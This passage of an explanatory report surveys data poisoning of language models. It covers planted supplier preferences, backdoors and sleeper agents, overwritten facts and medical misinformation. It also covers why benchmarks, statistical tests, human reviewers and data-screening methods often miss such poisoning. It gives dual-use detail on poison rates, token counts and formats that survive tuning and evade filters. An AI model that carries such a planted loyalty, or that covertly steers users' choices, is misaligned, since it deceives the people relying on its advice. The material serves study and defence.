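| 260 million | 53.3% | 59.8% | 68.4% | 73.0% | 54.8% | 59.0% | 57.7% | 59.7% |
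| 709 million | 52.1% | 63.2% | 69.8% | 72.9% | 53.5% | 55.0% | 56.2% | 54.4% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.6% | 54.0% |

Before tuning, the highest poison rate raised the largest model's preference from 52.5% to 71.5%. A hundredth of that rate raised it to 63.7%, more than half the full increase.

The poisoned share of the text on a subject only partly explains how so little poison could have this effect. At any given poison rate, that share was about the same for all five models because they were trained on the same kind of text. Yet at the lowest rate, the shift grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. The larger models were trained on more text and therefore on more poison, with about 520,000 poisoned tokens for the largest and 26,000 for the smallest.

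Models that read similar numbers of poisoned tokens tended to shift by similar amounts, though the pattern is loose. The 65-million-parameter model at the 0.01% poison rate and the 709-million-parameter model at the 0.001% rate both read a little under 300,000 poisoned tokens. Their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the poison rates differed tenfold. This resembles the near-constant number that Souly and colleagues found for backdoors, and it counts against the idea that a bigger crawl would dilute a planted preference. But the 150-million-parameter model read about 600,000 poisoned tokens at the 0.01% rate and shifted by 16.0 points, while the largest model read a similar number and shifted by 11.2.

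The poisoned text was also very repetitive. There were only 40 short texts for each pair of companies, so the largest model must have been trained on each one hundreds of times, even at the lowest poisoning rate. A real campaign might vary its wording more, and the experiment doesn't show whether that would strengthen or weaken the effect.

#### What instruction tuning removed

Clean instruction tuning removed most of the tilt, especially in the larger models. At the highest poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The 1.3-billion-parameter model had gone from 52.5% to 71.5% before tuning. After tuning, it was at 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for its clean baseline.

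Commercial models are far larger, but they may still keep some of this preference. The trend was measured only in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and with one tuning recipe, and a different recipe might remove more or less. In backdoor experiments by Hubinger and colleagues, larger models were more likely to keep the backdoors the researchers had planted.

The remaining differences are also hard to interpret. Graf and colleagues give no error bars. In the tuned 709-million-parameter model, the shift rose from 1.5 points to 2.7 and then fell to 0.9 as the amount of poison increased, which suggests noise of a point or two. But all 15 poisoned models in the table scored above their clean baselines after tuning. That would be unlikely if tuning had removed the effect completely, although the three models of each size share one baseline, so their results aren't independent. If the last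 2 or 3 points in the largest model are real, they are about half the shift that the purchasing office's attacker wants.

The test sentences also praise one company bluntly, and an assistant trained on careful conversations may rarely write that way. It could still favor the company through which advantages it mentions first or how it describes a drawback. The test can't show whether tuning removed the preference or only made it less visible in sentences like these.

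Graf and colleagues also varied the format of the poison. The results in the table come from poison written as a transcript with labelled speakers, which a developer could easily filter out. Poison without labels, closer to an ordinary comment, worked about as well before tuning, with a shift of 18.2 points in the largest model at the 0.1% rate. After tuning, the shift from unlabelled poison was gone in the largest model but was still 9.0 points in the smallest, larger than the shift from labelled poison.

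### Replacing an answer the model already had

Those models were poisoned during their initial pretraining. *Layer of Truth* tests models that had already learned the right answer before they were poisoned. The researchers took four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and resumed pretraining on new text, as developers do to update a model. The text covered 52 facts, each in a correct version and a plausible wrong one, such as Paris or Marseille as the capital of France. They wrote both versions in several styles, including news, encyclopedia entries and forum posts, to imitate the variety of the web.

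The new text covered only this subject, so the poison rate in this experiment is also the poison's share within the subject. When 10% of the text gave the wrong version, the models chose the planted answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50%, they chose it 27% to 33% of the time. The figure passed 55% only at poison rates of 90% or more, reaching about 64% in the largest model. The paper's abstract applies the 55% figure to all poison rates from 50% up, which its detailed results don't support.

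Answers that matched neither version stayed at roughly 25% to 35% throughout. The models moved from the right answer to the wrong one without becoming noticeably less definite, so a user looking for signs of uncertainty would have had no warning.

The researchers also measured how strongly each model favoured the correct answer over the planted one:

ΔLL = log p(correct answer) − log p(planted answer)

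A positive value means that the correct answer is the more probable one. The value can shrink a long way before it reaches zero and the answer changes. It starts far above zero for well-established facts but close to zero for a choice between two equally good suppliers. A given amount of poisoned data might therefore tilt a purchasing decision more easily than it would change a model's answer about the capital of France, though the paper didn't test preferences.

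During training, the answers tended to show no visible change for long stretches and then flip suddenly. When all of the text was wrong, a shift appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or some 100,000 tokens. A developer who tested the model shortly before such a shift would have found little wrong.

Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, the opposite of what we would expect if obscure subjects are easier to poison. However, the experiment gave every fact the same exposure, whereas on the web a famous subject has far more genuine text to compete with the poison.

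The poisoned model retained some of the correct answers. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and most of the change appeared in the last of them. Copying the clean model's internal state into the poisoned model at a chosen layer restored the preference for the correct answer in up to 56.8% of cases. At least part of the damage was therefore in how the model used its knowledge.

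The poisoning also had side effects. When asked what rubber object hockey players hit, one poisoned model answered "ball" instead of "puck". It also began to ignore instructions about the format of its answers. Commonsense reasoning got worse, though there was little change in scores on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model behaves as its developers intend. These effects could reveal an attack, but they came from training devoted entirely to 52 facts. A few poisoned documents in a large crawl would probably have much smaller side effects.

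### Harmful answers with unchanged exam scores

A medical experiment used a far lower overall poison rate, 0.001%. Alber and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they say that the misinformation filled 2,000 articles, cost US$5 to generate and led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content.

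The 4.8% could mean a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. If a clean model gave harmful answers 10% of the time, the poisoned one would give them about 10.5% of the time if the increase is relative, or 14.8% if it is in percentage points. Either increase would be modest for one user but serious for a service that answers millions of questions.

Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, report that the poisoned models' scores on standard medical benchmarks didn't change. NYU Langone, the hospital system where members of the team work, also reports that these benchmarks didn't detect the corruption. A possible reason is that the corrupted text's share of the training data varies by subject. A million tokens may be a noticeable part of a model's training text about vaccines but are a negligible part of its training text about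 broken bones or kidney disease. An exam that covers all of medicine contains few questions on the poisoned subject, and those may not test the planted claims.

The same thing can happen in fine-tuning. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (*Nature Communications*, 2025) describes fine-tuning models, including GPT-4o, to give bad advice about vaccines, drugs and medical tests. The models' scores on public medical benchmarks were close to those of versions trained on clean data. The attack needed a substantial number of poisoned examples, however, so a clinic that read its fine-tuning data would have a fair chance of finding some.

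*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a review of how health systems should manage these models, concludes that benchmark results alone can't serve as the main sign of safety. A tester who suspected that a model's vaccine claims were corrupted could write questions about vaccines and score the replies against reference answers. The purchasing office couldn't run such a test even if it suspected the right subject, because its questions have no reference answers.

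### How often a tilt acts, and how strongly

Untriggered bias usually has a small effect on many answers, whereas a backdoor acts rarely but can then determine the whole answer. A secret loyalty, a planted disposition to advance one party's interests covertly, could take either form. To compare them, multiply the number of decisions N by the share of decisions affected, q, and by the change in A's chance of winning each of those:

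extra orders for A = N × q × change in A's chance

If A and B are equally good on 1,000 orders, a bias that needs no trigger and raises A's chance of being chosen from 50% to 55% brings A about 50 extra orders. A backdoor might instead make the system always choose A when a trigger appears. If the trigger appears in 2% of orders, it affects 20 of them. A would have won ten of those anyway, so it gains ten. The trigger would have to appear in 10% of orders to bring A as many extra orders as the bias does.

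Counting orders treats them as equally valuable, which they rarely are. If one contract is worth more than the rest of the year's business, an attacker gains more from a backdoor that reliably wins that contract than from a slight advantage on every order. The attacker then needs the trigger to appear when that contract is being decided. For example, if the system reads quotations, a supplier could put the trigger in its own. The "sleeper agent" in Rosen and Anderson-Samways's list of military dangers is an extreme case, since it might need to act only once.

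A given amount of poison also seems to achieve more when it plants a backdoor than when it shifts a preference. Souly and colleagues planted a dependable backdoor with about 420,000 poisoned tokens. Graf and colleagues trained their largest model on about 520,000 at their lowest poison rate, and the shift in its preference was 11 points before instruction tuning and about 2 points afterward. The comparison is rough, because the models and measurements differed and Souly and colleagues didn't put their main backdoor through comparable later training. Hu and colleagues did put their backdoors through such training, and those that remained ranged from strong to very weak, depending on the trigger and the amount of poison.

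Clean text doesn't contain the trigger, which may explain why a backdoor needs so few examples and may also help it last. Clean fine-tuning does contain ordinary questions and balanced answers, which may weaken a general preference even if they never mention the two companies. This would fit the fading that Graf and colleagues measured, but their experiment doesn't establish the cause.

Some corruption falls between the two types. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) planted behaviour that needs no special phrase but appears only in one kind of task. They fine-tuned 12 models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 ordinary examples from 20 tasks and ten poisoned examples of a further task, such as writing a poem from a title. Each poisoned poem contained a chosen item, such as a particular country or year. After fine-tuning, the item appeared in 38.8% of the models' poems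 on average. With the most effective version of the poison, 11 of the 12 models included it more than 70% of the time.

The item appeared in fewer than 0.5% of answers on other tasks, on average, and scores on general benchmarks changed by about one percentage point. The ten poisoned examples made up only 1% of the fine-tuning set, but they were its only examples about writing poems. The success rate was lower for longer answers, falling from 34% at 100 words to 12% at 1,000.

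Sun and colleagues' result suggests how narrow a tilt could be, although they didn't test recommendations, and a country's name in a poem is much easier to spot than a slight preference for a supplier. If one contractor wrote all of the purchasing system's training examples about freight, the system might favour supplier A on freight orders alone, and testing it on orders for office furniture would not reveal the preference.

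## Why a missing answer hides corruption

A tester can measure how often a system recommends supplier A by asking it about enough orders. But the tester can't tell from that rate why the system recommends A, because a planted preference and an honest reading of the evidence can produce the same rate.

### Two causes behind one number

If a system recommends A with probability p, the odds on A are p ÷ (1 − p). The logarithm of the odds is zero when A and B are equally likely, positive when A is ahead and negative when B is. Influences that multiply the odds simply add up on this scale, which gives

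log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = q + b

Here q is the system's assessment of A's advantage on the evidence, and b is the planted bias, which is zero in a clean model. On an evenly matched order, q is 0, and a b of 0.2 raises A's chance of recommendation to 55%. A clean system that rates A slightly better, with a q of 0.2 and a b of 0, also recommends A 55% of the time, so the two systems look the same from outside.

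Asking about more orders doesn't help by itself. Each order has its own q, so a tester with results for 1,000 orders has 1,000 sums and 1,001 unknowns. Raising every q by 0.2 and lowering b by 0.2 would leave every sum unchanged. To separate q from b, the tester also needs cases with known answers, a change to the question that affects only the bias, a clean baseline, or later outcomes.

A reference answer tells the tester what the model should recommend, so any deviation is either bias from corruption or ordinary error. But reference answers mostly exist for questions where one option is clearly better, and a small bias barely shows there. The tester must also assume that the bias is the same on questions without a known answer, and an attacker has good reason to make it different.

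The tester can instead swap the two suppliers' names and leave the offers unchanged. If the log-odds that the system will choose an offer are q + b when it carries A's name, they become q − b after the swap. The difference is 2b, whatever q is. This swap test gives the wrong result if a name carries real information, such as a history of late deliveries.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives a general form of this reasoning for questions whose true answers nobody knows. If the true answers to several questions must be related in some way, the model's answers should be related in the same way. For example, a football team must get through the group stage to win the World Cup, so a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning should give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. A violation proves that at least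 one answer is wrong, but not which one. Finding no violation proves much less, because a model can exaggerate all of Argentina's chances and still keep them in the right order.

With a clean baseline, the tester subtracts the baseline's log-odds from the tested model's on the same order. The result is b plus any difference between the two models' assessments, which can be as large as the bias. After tuning, Graf and colleagues' clean models' preference for the chosen companies ranged from 51.3% to 56.5%, a gap of about 0.2 in log-odds. A baseline from the same developer may be a closer match, but it may also have been trained on the same poisoned pages.

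### The cost of finding a small tilt

Suppose the tester has assembled orders on which A and B are exactly balanced, so that a clean system would choose A half the time. Chance will still move the count away from half. The number of questions needed to tell a tilted rate p₁ from a known honest rate p₀ is roughly

n = [z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The value of z₁ sets how often the test flags a clean system, and z₂ sets how often it detects a tilted one. The usual values are 1.96, which gives a 5% false alarm rate counting tilts in either direction, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real tilt. With these values, telling 55% from 50% takes about 783 questions, and telling 53% from 50% takes about 2,180. Halving the tilt roughly quadruples the number of questions needed. An office with 100 evenly matched orders a year would need almost eight years of records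 to detect even the larger tilt.

If the tester has to estimate the honest rate by questioning a clean baseline, chance affects both counts. Writing p̄ for the average of the two rates, the number of questions for each model is

n = [z₁√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Telling 55% from 50% now takes about 1,565 questions per model, or 3,130 answers in all. Detecting a gap of 2.7 points, like the one that remained in Graf and colleagues' largest model after tuning, would take about 5,400 questions per model.

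Both formulas assume that the questions are independent. Asking about one order 783 times, or about 783 rewordings of a few orders, gives much less information than asking about 783 separate orders. The formulas also assume that the tester sees only the final choice. A tester who can read the model's probabilities needs fewer questions. If q varies between orders with a standard deviation of 1 and averages exactly zero, about 195 questions are enough to detect a b of 0.2. When both models answer the same questions, effects that an order has on both models can cancel out, which also reduces the number of questions needed.

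The assumption of balance is harder to meet. Suppose A is slightly better on the chosen orders, and a clean system picks it 52% of the time. The test with 783 questions would flag that system about one time in five. With 10,000 questions it would do so 98% of the time, because a larger sample makes the test more sensitive to any departure from 50%, whether it comes from a real difference in quality or from tampering.

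#### Rare triggers

Random testing can also miss a backdoor because its trigger may be rare. If the trigger appears in a share t of orders, the chance that n random orders all miss it is (1 − t)ⁿ. With a trigger in one order out of 10,000, a test of 783 orders has a 92% chance of missing it. The tester would need about 30,000 orders for a 95% chance of including at least one with the trigger, and even then the system's answer to that order would look reasonable.

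The overall count is no more useful. A trigger that always produces A would raise A's share from 50% to 50.005%, and detecting that difference would take about 785 million questions. But a tester who knew the trigger could test for its effect by putting it into six balanced orders, because six identical answers in a row would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

Ordinary test scores give little warning either, as with the poisoned medical models. Hershkovitz reports that effective attacks keep a model's accuracy on unpoisoned test data within about 1% of its original level.

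### Outcomes seen only for the option chosen

The office sees later outcomes only for the supplier it used, so those outcomes don't settle the matter. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the recorded outcome used to train a model or score it. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives lending and hiring as examples. A bank sees repayment or default only on the loans it makes, and an employer sees only the work of the people it hires.

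Bail decisions show how a missing answer can hide corruption. In a hypothetical court with 100 defendants, judges follow advice from an untampered AI system and release 80, of whom 68 return for trial, for a recorded return rate of 85%. An attacker then tampers with the system so that it overstates the risk for some defendants, and the judges detain 30 of the 80 people they would have released. Twenty-four of those 30 would have returned. The judges now release only 50 people, of whom 44 return, so the recorded rate rises to 88% even though the advice is worse. The court has no record that the 24 detained people would have come back.

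Adding the detained defendants to the record doesn't repair it. They appear in court because they are detained, so their appearance doesn't show what they would have done if released, as *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) explains. Working out what would have happened requires assumptions beyond the data, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

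The gap affects later models too. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on such records estimates whether defendants would return if a human had already judged them likely to, not whether defendants in general would. If the judges had followed corrupted advice, their records would contain no outcomes for the people wrongly detained, so a new model trained on those records would have no data to correct the error.

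Researchers have found partial remedies. One, which *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes among earlier work, relies on defendants being assigned to strict and lenient judges almost at random. The two groups of defendants are then alike on average, so the lenient judges' records show what happens to people whom the strict judges would have detained. The records still lack outcomes for defendants whom every judge detains. Another method treats consistent rejection by several decision-makers as evidence of a bad outcome, which is reasonable if they judged independently. If they all consulted the same corrupted system, their agreement could result from the attacker's bias.

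In medicine, the treatment itself can determine whether anyone observes a recovery. For neurological prognosis, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) scores a model in the ordinary way on patients whose outcomes are certain, and uses experts' guesses about what would have happened under different treatment for the rest. These guesses are imperfect, but they don't depend on the model being tested unless the experts have been using it.

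The purchasing office could compare the suppliers itself by assigning closely matched orders to A or B by coin toss, but it may still need a large sample. If A delivers late on 10% of orders and B on 12%, telling them apart with the same error rates as before takes about 3,840 orders from each. And if the two suppliers are equally good, a system that favours A deprives B of sales without changing the service the office gets, so delivery records will never provide evidence against the system.

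### Whether people notice biased advice

Many organisations have a person approve each recommendation, but that person will find little to object to in any single one if the bias shows only across many. Experiments also suggest that reviewers can adopt a system's bias as their own.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with a choice much like the one between A and B. They had 528 people in the United States screen CVs in 1,526 hiring scenarios, with four minutes in each to choose three candidates out of five. Two candidates were white, and two came from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The researchers matched the work histories of these four for quality. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so anyone paying attention had to choose more candidates from one group than from the other.

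Without AI advice, participants favoured white candidates for high-status jobs 49% of the time. They did so 75% of the time when a simulated AI favoured white candidates in 74% of its recommendations, compared with 25% when the AI favoured them in 26%. When the AI always favoured one group, participants favoured that group about 90% of the time. Participants who rated the advice as poor still followed much of it, and hiring experience made no significant difference.

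The participants were online volunteers making hypothetical choices, and several comparisons for moderate bias weren't statistically significant. The weakest tilt in the experiment, averaged over jobs, was about 61 to 39, so saying that people would follow a 55% tilt as closely is an extrapolation.

Few people notice such steering even when it is much stronger. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a real catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles counted as sponsored. Participants who used a search page with those titles near the top chose one 22.4% of the time, close to chance. Those who talked to a chatbot told to promote the sponsored titles chose one 61.2% of the time. When the chatbot was also told to hide its purpose, the figure fell to 40.7%, and only 14.6% of participants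 reported any bias. Concealment removed about half of the gain over chance, but participants still chose sponsored books about twice as often as they would have by chance.

Salvi and colleagues also found that 55.5% of participants still chose a promoted book when shown a warning and a "Sponsored" label, not significantly fewer than without them. In all these cases the bias came from the chatbot's instructions rather than its weights. A chatbot can also argue for a choice over a whole conversation, so the figures may overstate the effect of a brief recommendation.

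Advice can mislead people even when one option is better by design. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 233 participants faced imaginary financial and emotional dilemmas, each with one good option and three harmful ones. In the financial dilemmas, participants moved to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases when they talked to an agent with a hidden aim, against 28.3% with a neutral agent (the abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%). Of the participants who talked to the agent with a hidden aim, 86.8% still found it helpful, and 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked.

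Training doctors to use AI critically offers limited protection. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on the subject. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 14.0 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

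People may be more likely to accept wrong advice after a run of good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of a supposed AI product. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced ones from 79.7% to 19.8%. A corrupted model that gives sound advice on most subjects would build trust in the same way.

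#### Studies with smaller effects

Other researchers have found people much less likely to follow wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%. After seeing an AI's advice, they changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with no planted errors. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assessments, and adopting its error did harm in 12.

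Human oversight can reduce bias. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), recruiters who reviewed an AI's suggestions reached a gender-fairness score of 0.791, compared with at most 0.699 for the AI alone. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that participants trusted AI advisers more than human ones but made similar donations whether they were advised by an AI, a person or nobody. The AI advisers had no planted bias, so this shows only that trust doesn't always change behaviour.

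The disagreement may come partly from what the reviewers could compare the advice with. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* had already made their own estimates and could check the AI's advice against the sample in front of them. Wilson and colleagues' participants were choosing between equally good candidates, so the CVs gave them no reason to reject the recommendation. A buyer deciding between A and B is in the same position as these participants.

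Monitoring reviewers' accuracy may not expose the influence either. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that recommendations lowered the amount of evidence participants required before saying yes, while their measured performance stayed the same.

Reviewers do better when they are shown which advice to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors reviewed six cases with errors in three of the recommendations. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's general benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. Because the light depends on other models' ratings, it would stay green if those models had been trained on the same poisoned data. It would also provide little information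 when both options were defensible.

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) displayed a measure of possible ethnic bias beside each parole recommendation. Their 48 participants made less biased decisions with the display than unaided, but only marginally less biased ones than with balanced AI advice and no display. The researchers generated the bias figures at random for the experiment. In real use, somebody would first have to measure b, which the purchasing office can't do.

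Partial reliance on the system also makes the tilt harder to detect. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, cites one study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and others in which judges often overrode them. If the purchasing staff accept the system's advice on 70% of balanced orders and choose evenly on the rest, A's share falls from 55% to 53.5%. This limits the attacker's gain, but an auditor now needs about 1,600 completed orders to find the tilt instead of 783. Keeping the system's original recommendations along with the final choices would avoid the need for a larger sample.

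### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good test can produce mostly false alarms if few models are corrupted. Let r be the share of models that are corrupted, s the chance that the test flags a corrupted one, and f the chance that it flags a clean one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged model is corrupted is

s × r ÷ [s × r + f × (1 − r)]

Nobody knows r, the share of models that are corrupted. If it is one in 1,000, then 10,000 models include ten corrupted ones. The test with 783 questions catches 80% of corrupted models (s) and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones (f), so it would flag eight of the ten and about 500 clean models. Fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. Even with a far better test, with an s of 99% and an f of 1%, only about 9% of alarms would be real.

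The same arithmetic limits ordinary software checks. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (Xu, 2026) examined 13 automated checks on an AI system that builds interactive programs. The check that best separated working programs from broken ones flagged 63 of 235 broken programs and 15 of 315 acceptable ones. If 10% of programs were broken, this check would correctly flag 2.7% of all programs and wrongly flag 4.3%.

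The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on where a model comes from. If one in ten models from an unknown uploader were corrupted, 64% of the alarms from the 783-question test would be real. A second test also helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If one in 1,000 models were corrupted, a model that failed two such tests would have about a 20% chance of being corrupted. But two tests that both react to a clean model's tendency to favor A will raise the same false alarm.

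A tester can instead make the test stricter. Cutting f from 5% to 0.1%, while keeping s at 80%, raises the number of questions needed from 783 to about 1,700. Among the 10,000 models, the test would then flag eight corrupted ones and about ten clean ones. This works only if the clean models choose A 50% of the time. If they all chose A 52% of the time, the stricter test would flag about 5% of them, again producing about 500 false alarms.

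## Screening the training data

A developer can look for poisoned examples in the training data before the model gives any advice. Without reference answers, a screening method has to compare each example with something else, such as the other examples, a second model's judgement or a record of where the example came from. It misses any poisoned example that looks genuine in that comparison. Screening also can't detect model tampering, because editing a model's weights doesn't change its training data.

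### Trimming the records that fit worst

In a regression model, records can be checked against each other when there is no reference answer. Jagielski and colleagues, who designed the attack on warfarin dosing, also proposed a defence called TRIM. The user must know or guess how many records are false, and most records must be genuine. If n records are genuine, TRIM fits the model to n records picked at random and measures how far every record in the dataset lies from the fitted model. It then keeps the n closest records, refits the model, and repeats until the error stops changing, which took a few dozen rounds at most.

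In the earlier example, five genuine patients have doses that rise from 10 to 50 mg, and one false record gives 10 mg to a patient who needs 50. If the first random choice leaves out the patient with a measurement of 3, the fitted line is about dose = 5.15x + 8.5, where x is the measurement. This line misses the false record by 24 mg and every genuine one by less than 16 mg, so TRIM drops the false record. The next fit gives the correct line, dose = 10x.

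TRIM can go wrong if it starts from a different set of records. If the first set leaves out the genuine patient on 50 mg, the fitted line is dose = 2x + 16. That patient is 24 mg from the line and the false record is 16 mg from it, so TRIM keeps the same five records and stops. It then recommends 26 mg for a patient who needs 50 mg. In this example, the user could run TRIM from several starts and keep the line with the lowest error. In general, as Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge, no efficient algorithm is certain to find the best set of records.

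Their guarantee applies only to that best set. Let α be the number of false records divided by the number of genuine ones. For ordinary least squares, they prove that on some group of (1 − α)n genuine records,

error after TRIM ≤ (1 + α ÷ (1 − α)) × error of a model trained on clean data

With 1,000 genuine records and 200 false ones, α is 0.2, so the error on 800 of the genuine records is at most 1.25 times the clean model's. The theorem does not limit the error on the other 200, which might all come from patients with the same rare gene. In most of the experiments, which used health, loan and house-price data, the overall error was within 1% of the clean model's.

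Those experiments tested only attacks meant to increase overall error. TRIM will keep false records that lie close to the genuine ones, though these can't shift the result far. If a tenth of the warfarin records gave doses 5 mg too low, few would stand out, because even clean models miss the right dose by about 8.5 mg on average. The recommended doses would fall by only about 0.5 mg. That hardly matters for a dose, but an equally small shift in a score that compares two suppliers could decide every order for which they were otherwise tied.

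### Looking for a separate group inside the model

Text has no fitted line from which to measure distance, so researchers have measured distances inside the model instead. Each layer of a neural network represents an input as a list of numbers. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) suggested in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that the lists for examples with a trigger should form a separate group, because the network learns to react strongly to the trigger.

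To apply their method to an image classifier, a developer first trains a network on the suspect data and collects the representations of all images that share a label. The next step is to subtract the average representation and find the direction v along which the results vary most. Each image then gets the score

score = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

where R(x) is the image's representation and R̄ is the average. The developer removes the images with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as an attacker is thought to have added, and trains a new network from scratch on the rest.

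This worked well in experiments in 2018. Tran and colleagues added 500 poisoned images to the 5,000 genuine ones with a given label, and screening left at most seven of the poisoned images. The backdoor had worked on about 90% or more of test images before screening, but after the network was retrained on the remaining images, it worked about as rarely as in a clean network.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates poisoned images from genuine ones if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ² ÷ ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the images and σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. For this guarantee, the averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart if 5% of the images are poisoned, and about 110 apart if 0.05% are. The method may still work at shorter distances, but the formula shows why rare poison is harder to find.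 *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, published in 2019, tested the method on poisoned images whose representations lay close to those of genuine images. In most tests it found none of the 100 poisoned images among 800, although the threshold allowed it to flag 135.

Results for language models are mixed. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested models that write short summaries of computer code, using three kinds of trigger at poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The usual version of the method looks at ten directions instead of one. In five of the nine combinations, another setting left the backdoor less effective than the usual version did. With a trigger that varied between examples and a 5% poison rate, the backdoor worked every time after the usual screening, but only 4.3% of the time with the best setting.

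Le and colleagues found the best settings by retraining models and testing them with the trigger, which a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't do. The best number of directions also depended on the poison rate, which a developer wouldn't know either. Using more directions worked much better at a 1% rate, while using fewer worked slightly better at higher rates. The search covered 252 combinations of settings and took 1,260 hours on Nvidia A100 processors, even though the models were much smaller than today's assistants.

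They also tried a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5 billion parameters and a 1% poison rate. When the trigger was always the same, the backdoor worked 100% of the time under both the usual and the improved setting. More than 99.9% of the data left after screening was clean, but the remaining poisoned examples were enough to plant the backdoor.

An untriggered bias would probably be even harder to find this way. Web text has no labels to group it by, and the poisoned text contains no trigger to set it apart. A planted review that praises supplier A for prompt delivery probably has much the same representation as a genuine review that does so.

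### Having a language model read the data

A developer can also tell a second model what to look for, have it rate each document and remove those that score above some threshold. Automatic screening works well when the poison is badly written or openly harmful. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), even a simpler tool, a standard quality classifier, rated all the poisoned text as low quality. Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that a language model could pick out training conversations that encouraged extreme acts in a politician's favour, though less precisely as such conversations became rarer.

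Well-written poison is harder to catch. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 ordinary ones about mathematics. The researchers tried several tools that look for unusual examples and a language model that judged quality. Most settings found no poison, and even the best missed the majority. This poison was meant to extract private data from the model, not to slant its advice. But it escaped because each example read like a normal one on its subject, and the same reason would also apply to slanted reviews.

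Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested defences against poisoned fine-tuning data made up of short answers to ordinary questions. The answers carried a hidden preference for a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, without openly mentioning it. In one test, they had a model remove suspicious examples after telling it what the target was and how the poison worked, which is more help than any real developer could give. In another, a model rewrote every answer. None of the 11 defences they tried on the data, including spectral signatures, consistently stopped the attack, though some did stop more conventional poison. Even a classifier trained on labelled samples of the poison identified which of five datasets an example came from only about 30% of the time, against 20% by chance.

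To measure the effect, Draganov and colleagues asked the fine-tuned models to name their favourite country, president and so on, in 50 different ways. In one set of tests, Qwen3-14B gave the planted answer 96% of the time when the target was Reagan and 12% of the time when it was Catholicism. Models fine-tuned on clean data never gave it. Corrupted data may influence an answer about favourites more easily than a comparison between two detailed offers, which the researchers didn't test.

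Most of these experiments used entirely poisoned datasets. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean examples, success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, not the number, which is the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found for backdoors. Poisoning 2,000 examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 out of 10,000. A few such examples scattered through a web crawl might therefore do nothing, but the danger is greater when one contractor supplies a whole fine-tuning set.

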